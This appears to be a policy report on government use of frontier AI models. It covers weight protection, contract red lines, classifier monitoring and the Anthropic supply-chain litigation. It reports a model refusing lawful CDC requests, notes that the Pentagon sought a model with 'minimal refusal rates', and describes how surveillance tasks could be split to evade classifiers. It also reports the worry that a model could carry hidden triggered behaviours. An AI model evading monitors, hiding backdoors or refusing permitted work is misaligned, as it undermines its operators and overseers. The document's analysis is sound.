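The protection can also help a ministry that uses a developer's hosted service, because attestation can show that the host's staff can't read the ministry's prompts. But as *From Models to Services* notes, customers can turn on or check this protection only if the provider lets them.

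A system may protect the prompts without protecting the weights. An older method called Slalom shows the difference. A layer of a model multiplies the input X by the weights W. Slalom's protected area adds random numbers R to the input and sends X + R to an ordinary, unprotected GPU, which returns (X + R)W. The protected area has already calculated RW, so it can subtract it:

(X + R)W − RW = XW

It then checks the result with a test that takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. The GPU never receives the real input, but it has all the weights of that layer. The method would therefore suit a ministry that wants to hide its questions from a cloud company, but not a developer that wants to hide its weights from a ministry.

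The newer GPUs can cover both, now with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Poorly configured software ran 30% to 40% slower. Most of the slowdown came from encrypted communication, while the calculations ran at almost full speed. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, because the GPUs exchange more data during training.

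Jain and colleagues put the usual slowdown at 10% to 20% and wrote that most models therefore run without this protection. Asad and Grunseid's figures come from newer hardware and carefully tuned software, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what operators get today. Either way, a ministry with a few thousand users could probably tolerate the slowdown.

An air gap complicates the last three steps, since the hardware can't send the developer its fingerprint. Someone could carry the messages back and forth, but the ministry would have to repeat this whenever it restarted the machine or updated the software. The developer could instead install a device at the site that checks the fingerprint and releases the key. This is more practical, but it gives the ministry physical possession of the device that holds the key.

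The parties also have to agree on when the key expires. A key that expires soon lets the developer end the arrangement by not renewing it, but few armies would accept a system that might stop during a crisis because the courier bringing a new key was late.

### Where the hardware falls short

Confidential computing protects better against attackers who control the computer's software than against someone with physical access to the machine, tools and time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a trend towards protected hardware that runs fast but gives up resistance to physical attacks. Cloud customers therefore still have to trust the cloud company to guard the building. In a government installation, the developer has to trust the government to do so, even though the government may be the party it wants to protect the weights from.

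Sources disagree about whether the weights also stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain and colleagues write that current Nvidia hardware only controls access to this memory and stores the contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. Jain and colleagues' description seems more reliable here because they give a specific technical reason, whereas Asad and Grunseid took the security as given and measured only the speed. If it is right, someone who can physically probe the memory could read the weights.

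The protection has other gaps. An attacker can sometimes infer secrets from the way a chip behaves, such as how long an operation takes, or exploit calculations that the chip starts early and then discards. The protection also has to cover every component that handles the weights, because a single unprotected machine in a group defeats it. Everyone involved has to trust the chip manufacturers, since attestation depends on their keys, and a foreign government may be reluctant to rely on American companies. The protection also makes incidents harder to investigate because it keeps out security staff as well as attackers.

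Jain and colleagues propose making stolen weights harder to use. Ordinary software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the memory can work out how the model fits together. Their system, CloakLM, breaks up the blocks, shuffles the layers and scatters the pieces. The authorised software can still find the pieces and runs at nearly full speed. They did not design CloakLM to guarantee secrecy, and it doesn't work against anyone who controls the operating system. The developer may have that control in a rented data centre, but on a ministry's own machines the ministry's administrators usually would. There, CloakLM would protect the weights from a passing technician but not from the administrators.

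### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues describe how the tamper-proof hardware module that RAND recommended might work. The sealed device, which they call a secure weight module, would take in prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

Banks already use sealed devices of this kind to protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need effectively a whole GPU. The proposed chip has a write-once memory area for the weights and a second area for prompts, answers and intermediate results. Fixed connections between the two would let the chip calculate with the weights without moving them into the second area. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

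Today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. A module would have no operating system or general-purpose software to attack. It would also be simpler, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks were impossible. Gekker and colleagues suggest the module for places where ordinary confidential computing isn't enough, such as highly sensitive national security sites.

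Nobody can buy such a module yet. The current US standard for tamper-resistant devices was not written with state attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to such attackers would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. It would also have to run large models without much loss of speed and remain secure while being updated. Until then, a government that wants a frontier model on its own machines has to rely on existing chips, guards and the honesty of its staff.

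The module would not stop distillation, because it has to give useful answers. It could return less information with each answer, hide the model's reasoning, add small random changes to its answers or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but nobody has shown how much protection these measures would give. Distillation would be easier to hide at an isolated site than on a public service. A ministry could collect answers on its own network for years and use them to train a replacement without breaking the module's seal.

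## Can a developer control what a government does with its model?

A government that has lawfully bought access to a model may still use it in ways the developer wanted to rule out, such as spying on its own citizens. Protecting the weights from theft does not prevent this. The developer has to detect the misuse and stop it, and most ways of doing so depend on the developer hosting the model.

### The means of control

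A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen requests and answers with classifiers, keep logs, and place its own staff with the customer. It can also write limits into the contract and end it if the customer breaks them. All of these controls become weaker if the developer gives the customer the weights.

| Means | While the developer hosts the model | After the customer gets the weights |
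|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | The developer can adjust them by retraining the model | They remain, but the customer can train them away |
| Classifiers | The developer runs and updates them | The customer can leave them out, unless locked hardware requires them |
| Logs | The developer can search them if the contract and clearances allow it | The customer keeps them |
| Cleared staff on site | They can compare what officials tell them with the logs | They see what the customer shows them |
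| Contract terms | They bind the customer, and the logs may reveal a breach | They bind the customer, but the developer may never learn of a breach |
| Termination | The developer can switch off the service | The developer can demand the file back, but can't be sure that no copy remains |

Anthropic was already using most of these safeguards on classified networks before OpenAI arrived there. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work, refused some requests. Separate classifiers could block others or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor what officials asked. The contract also prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human in the decision chain. Nobody had complained that the model refused something it should have done, and Anthropic had not objected to any military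 use. But it was unclear whether the contract guaranteed the monitoring or the Pentagon merely tolerated it, which would matter in a dispute.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, with models for classified work. Hours before the two sides reached the agreement, the Pentagon had moved to blacklist Anthropic for insisting on limits on the use of its models. OpenAI said it had three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

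The model runs only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack and decides what is in it. It does not supply a version of the model without safety training. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the department, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI said this architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

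After protests from the public and staff at OpenAI and Google, OpenAI and the department added new wording to their agreement on 2 March. It bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the original deal had been "rushed" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

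OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) warns that a restriction in one section of a contract can lapse under conditions in another. Any judgement of the terms is therefore provisional.

### What "all lawful purposes" permits

The contract's main clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This is much narrower than OpenAI's red line, because the published text doesn't require human control beyond what those rules already require.

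The policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out. The department can also rewrite its own policies. Few statutes or court rulings deal with military AI, and a former CIA lawyer argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach a "lawful purposes" clause.

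OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not achieve this. American courts ordinarily take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time someone acts. In 1871, for example, a railway gave an injured couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour the couple's passes. Companies that want the old law to keep governing a contract add a "freezing clause", and the excerpts OpenAI published don't contain one.

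Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that such a clause would bind the US government, because a government cannot sign away its power to make laws. This part of their argument is less convincing. The railway case was about a law that became stricter, whereas OpenAI's problem would be a law that became looser. A customer can promise not to use a product in a way that the law later allows without limiting Congress's power. But OpenAI would have needed a written term that bans the use whatever the law says, and the published sentence about weapons makes the ban depend on the law.

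The March wording on surveillance is stronger. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thought its limit on commercial data would go beyond existing law if the department followed it in good faith. But he also described how a less scrupulous lawyer could get around it. Intelligence law defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications, so searching location records that the government has bought would not count. A single search would not be "tracking" or "monitoring" either, because both words imply continuing activity.

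The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were American, the military had location data on nearly a million Americans and could say it had not been looking for them. The wording also seems to leave out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily.

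### What a classifier can tell about purpose

OpenAI relies on a safety stack as well as its contract. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it could block a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract only lets the company dispute the use afterwards.

However, a classifier works from the text of requests and answers, and the red lines are mostly about what people do with the answers. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 200 buildings by how likely each is to contain a command post. The officer may be writing a report, preparing a strike that a commander will review, or supplying a system that attacks the top five automatically. The request could be identical in all three cases. The classifier might detect that requests arrive every few seconds in the same format,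 which suggests that software is sending them, but it can't determine how the answers are used. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge, as quoted by Transformer, that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack.

Surveillance should be easier to detect, because the request often has to include the personal data. A classifier can recognise a list of names, phones and places in Ohio, but it can't determine whether a phone's owner is a citizen or whether the government collected the record deliberately. Software can also split the work into requests that don't look suspicious individually, such as tidying a table, matching two lists and summarising the results.

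False alarms limit how strict the classifier can be. Suppose officials send a million requests and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 90 would be real. Reviewers would have to check about 112 alarms for each violation they found. If the classifier blocked everything it flagged, it would block nearly 10,000 legitimate military requests. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare, and a military customer is unlikely to tolerate many wrongful refusals.

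Cleared staff could fill in some of the context the classifier lacks by asking which program sends the requests and who acts on the answers. But a security clearance doesn't entitle its holder to know about every operation, and an engineer who learned of a violation could not simply describe it to uncleared colleagues or the public. When The Atlantic asked how the safety architecture would work, OpenAI gave no further details. It has not said publicly whether its staff can read individual requests, how long it keeps logs, or who decides that a red line has been crossed.

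OpenAI has since put Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, in charge of its limits on military artificial intelligence, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November. Her background makes her better placed than most to know which questions to ask, but the department still decides how much to tell her.

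It is also unclear how OpenAI would enforce the exclusion of intelligence agencies. Laperruque asks what would happen if a joint task force included NSA staff, or if an intelligence agency asked another part of the department to run a search for it. In both cases, the request would come from an authorised account.

### From the cloud to a weapon

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. The technical reasoning is sound, because a large cloud model is a poor choice for steering a drone in its last seconds of flight. Jamming can disrupt the cloud connection, and CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* notes that running a model locally avoids delays where milliseconds matter.

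But many decisions in a weapon system come before those last seconds. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often have a small vision model on board that recognises the target, while everything else happens in the cloud. Anthropic rejected OpenAI's distinction for this reason. A frontier model could choose the target, plan the route and send the order, and a much simpler program on the drone could do the rest.

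Cloud models already help to select targets. The Maven Smart System, a command platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the US military, combines data from sensors, commercial brokers and the open web to recommend strikes. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that Maven's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Maven in the Iran campaign.

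A military system that uses a model is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides whether to attack. But the person makes that decision in Palantir's software or in a command room, so the developer's safety systems have no record of it. If the military removed the human review, the model might receive the same requests as before.

Human review can also achieve little. Laperruque mentions Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute on each target the software proposed. One operator described his contribution as "a stamp of approval". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Cloud-only deployment does not reduce this danger.

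OpenAI's architecture therefore supports a narrower claim than the one the company made. OpenAI can keep the model off drones, see what passes through its own service, and block requests whose wording shows they are forbidden, but it cannot verify by these means alone that a person reviewed a strike or that an answer did not end up in a surveillance database.

### When the filter blocks a lawful request

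OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and the department says it may use the system for every lawful purpose. Tillipman asks which prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use, and the published text doesn't settle the question. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's talks cared so much about the wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that refused lawful requests. Some people at OpenAI evidently read the clause differently.

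In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets these constraints to include technical filters as well as contract terms. Altman told his employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

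Google accepted weaker terms in April. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cited The Information. The deal gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It still includes a statement that the military should not use the model for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Google can't check compliance on air-gapped networks, as The Next Web noted.

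OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the customer breaks the terms. Termination would come only after a violation, and would also take the model away from every legitimate user. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's legal position also depends on how the government bought the model, the type of contract and what the parties negotiated. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute usually has to keep delivering and claim money later. Press reports suggest that the AI deals are "other transactions", a more flexible type of agreement outside the main purchasing rules. In these, the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

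Even a developer with a clear right to stop supplying its model may be unable to do so in wartime. Tillipman cites a report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A developer that hosts the model can cut off access, but the government may be able to order it not to.

### The contracts that The Intercept obtained

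In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and some later amendments. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, and company engineers work closely with the military.

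The government had redacted much of the text, but the rest suggests that the companies know more about military uses than an ordinary software supplier would, which should help them notice a violation. The companies also appear to help build the systems they are supposed to monitor, so they would be reporting on their own work.

An updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003 calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreement and said it would not provide models with the "guardrails off".

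OpenAI's spokesperson said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

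The documents don't settle whether OpenAI agreed. On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, which fits Hegseth's January order. A low refusal rate can serve legitimate purposes, since a bomb disposal unit needs a model that will discuss explosives. Training a model to refuse less would also leave OpenAI's separate classifiers in place. But refusals are the only technical safeguard that automatically comes with the weights, so few technical safeguards would remain if the military got its own copy of such a model.

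### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon believes that suppliers should have none of this control. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, has argued that no single company should decide the military's rules and policies, according to Toh and Mullins. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs OpenAI. An official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the department's business was "warfighting", and the department insisted that it should handle national security under the law without a company dictating to it.

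Developers' restrictions also create practical problems. A filter that blocks a lawful request in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, and the engineer who wrote it will not be held responsible. If the military uses four companies' models, it could have to work under four different sets of rules. Scientific American reported that a senior official considered Anthropic's restrictions unworkable because they left so much grey area. What counts as mass surveillance is indeed unclear. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the magazine that by a simple definition, it includes any mass data collection that someone asks an AI to look at.

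This is a strong case against a company deciding individual military questions, but a weaker one against a company declining to sell for certain uses, since the government can still buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution to such a disagreement was to cancel the contract.

The argument from democracy also depends on elected representatives having set the limits. As of late April 2026, Congress had passed no law setting such limits on military AI, according to Axios. The department interprets the existing rules itself, sometimes in secret. Laperruque notes that the executive has never published its reasons for believing it may buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on the question.

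Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide how the government may use a model, because a contract binds only the parties and they can change it without public debate. Toh and Mullins also want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, so that it depends less on what companies will allow. The former CIA lawyer wants new statutes too, but in the meantime would have contracts set procedures instead of pointing to existing law. Under these contracts, the developer could review each new kind of use before it began and could withdraw its model, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about weapons.

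Michael would presumably object to that right of review because it gives a company a say before the military acts. A statute would avoid this objection, and the developer's filters could then enforce rules the developer had not chosen. Someone would still have to detect when officials broke those rules, and on a classified network the developer's logs may be the only record outside the department's control.

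## Does a closed model leave a government dependent on its supplier?

For a government that relies on a closed model, the supplier is one of the threats to plan for. The supplier could stop providing the model because of a dispute, a bankruptcy or an order from its own government. It could also change how the model behaves or forbid uses that officials consider necessary. Officials can do little about this themselves because they cannot retrain a closed model and can study it only by testing its answers.

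A supplier that hosts the model can cut off a ministry's access in minutes. It has less power over a copy on a classified network, where someone else has to install every change. The US military was using Claude on such networks when it declared Anthropic a national security risk in March 2026. The lawsuits that followed depended partly on how much power Anthropic still had over the model.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

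*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Judge Rita Lin, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which the parties agree on. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

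On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

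Lin took these two threats as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The threats are easier to reconcile if the department feared dependence. A customer can distrust the seller of a product it badly needs, and that distrust matters more as the need grows.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. His department formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei that he thought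 the two sides were "very close" on the draft contract.

Claude was harder for the military to give up than for civilian agencies. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week, and several other civilian agencies blocked access within days. The military wanted up to six more months of service from a company it had just called a security risk. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Removing a model built into other military software takes a government much longer than replacing a chatbot.

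### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

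Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, explained why in a sworn declaration:

- Anthropic's role is limited to handing the model to the department or its main contractor.
- The deployed model is static, so it can't change or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic cannot log in to the deployed model, alter it or shut it down.
- It cannot see the department's prompts.
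- An update means training a whole new model to replace the old one, and the cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it.

Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two remaining bans, beyond any refusals it had trained into the model. The newsletter thezvi had reported instead that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what officials asked and that classifiers could block requests, but Ramasamy's declaration is better evidence, because it was made under oath and the government did not rebut it.

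The government eventually dropped the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a future version before delivery to reflect the company's moral and political judgements.

That worry is harder to dismiss, because testers can compare a new model's answers with the old one's, but they can't try every prompt. A supplier could hide a behaviour by making it appear only in response to a prompt that testers were unlikely to try. However, any supplier could do this, and Lin noted that the department had never explained why its own tests would be insufficient. According to the government, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the department no longer trusted it.

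The department had two incidents to support its distrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But he did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

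In the other incident, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nobody had acted maliciously, but an agency doing lawful work had to wait for its supplier to correct the model.

Michael also described a more direct dependence. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. Still, a commander would have good reason to object to having to make such a call, because the company might refuse or not answer in time.

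Anthropic had no access to the model, but others outside the department could still stop it. Whoever runs the servers can stop the software on them, and for Claude this was a cloud company or a contractor. A ministry therefore has to ask its cloud company the same questions as its AI developer. OpenAI's contract also makes the designation look odd. Under that contract, OpenAI keeps running its own filters around the model, so on the technical facts the Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though it had less control over a running system than OpenAI.

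### Two courts on the same fact

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Only the appeals court in Washington may review a designation under the second law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company "undisputedly" lacked access to deployed models and that the law targets covert acts, not openly stated contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

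The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applies the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested.

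The majority held that Anthropic controls Claude by training each new version, so it did not need to find that a remote switch existed. It also held that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Katsas had raised the point at the May hearing. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said it didn't matter whether one looked at the current model or the one everyone would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then.

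A rough calculation shows how fast a frozen copy falls behind. By RAND's figures, the effective computing behind the best models grows about fifteenfold a year. After t months without an update, a model is behind by a factor of:

15^(t ÷ 12)

That is a factor of about two after three months and four after six. The copy gets no worse, so it could still summarise reports as well as before. The lost updates matter most in contests such as hacking, where an enemy's models keep improving.

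The courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Anthropic could not stop the Claude model the military already had, but it could decide what the next one would be like. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson did not accept the majority's definition or the idea that Anthropic was dangerous. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

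Henderson's dissent depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for any motive, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow. For the majority, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that it therefore covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

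She also said that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, develops this objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It thinks the ruling treats ordinary licence terms as hostile acts.

The majority's reading is very broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and so "controls" the product in a way that "denies" a function. On that reading, the law provides no way to distinguish a risky supplier from a safe one, so the Secretary decides which suppliers are risky.

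Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in court, defended the designation and argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He is right that an honest supplier's restriction can leave a soldier without a needed function, as sabotage can. But a supplier that states its restrictions in advance gives the customer time to buy something else, unlike a saboteur. The government said ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that those rules appear to cover subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

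### The appeal and the removal of Claude

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

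For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the military can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. In early March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The order doesn't prove that they met the deadline, and former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn's account of slow software approvals is a reason to doubt that they did.

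The government still needed Anthropic's best model after blacklisting the company, and other parts of the government were moving towards working with it. In April, Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy the model.

### When the supplier's government intervenes

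A foreign ministry that uses an American model depends on both the company and the US government, so it can lose the model even if it is on excellent terms with the company.

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers until 1 July. A ministry abroad could have lost access for those 19 days even if it had kept to every term of its contract.

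The suspension also affected American customers. An online service can usually tell which country a request comes from, but often can't tell the user's nationality. A company that has to exclude foreign nationals immediately may find it safest to exclude everyone. Governments that share a commercial service can therefore lose access to it because of a rule aimed at someone else.

A copy on the ministry's own machines would have kept running, but one is hard to get. Sending the weights abroad is itself an export, and a government that won't let foreigners query a model is unlikely to let them have the weights. Even if the ministry already had a copy, the US government could stop the company from sending a new version.

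### Several suppliers

The simplest remedy is to buy from more than one company. By the end of July 2025, the Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had other vendors. Contractors can switch models too. After the designation, one of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a competing model.

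An agency needs more than a contract with another supplier to be able to switch models. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency has to repeat its tests and adjust its software. It also has to get security approval for the replacement. It can do much of this in advance by keeping its data and software separate from any one model and approving a second model before it needs one.

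Several suppliers also give little protection against an event that hits all of them. Suppose that each of n suppliers has an independent chance p of becoming unavailable during a crisis, and that there is a chance c of a single government order that stops them all. The chance that a ministry has no model is:

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The following figures are invented for illustration. Each American supplier has a 5% chance of cutting off a ministry independently of the others, and there is a 2% chance that a single order stops all of them. A ministry with one supplier then has a 6.9% chance of losing its only model. With three suppliers, the chance of losing all three falls to about 2%, and nearly all of that comes from the single order. A fourth American supplier would barely help. To reduce the risk further, a foreign government has to find a supplier in another country or keep a model of its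 own.

A second closed model would be no easier to inspect. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials would know just as little about how its replacement reached its answers, although they could compare the two models' answers and investigate any differences.

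### Weights in escrow

Companies that buy essential software sometimes have a neutral third party, called an escrow agent, keep a copy of the source code. The agent gives it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A government could ask for the same arrangement for a model's weights.

The agent would need the software that runs the model and instructions for setting it up, as well as the weights, and the developer would have to deposit every new version. The government would want to test the package on its own hardware from time to time, because a faulty copy might otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

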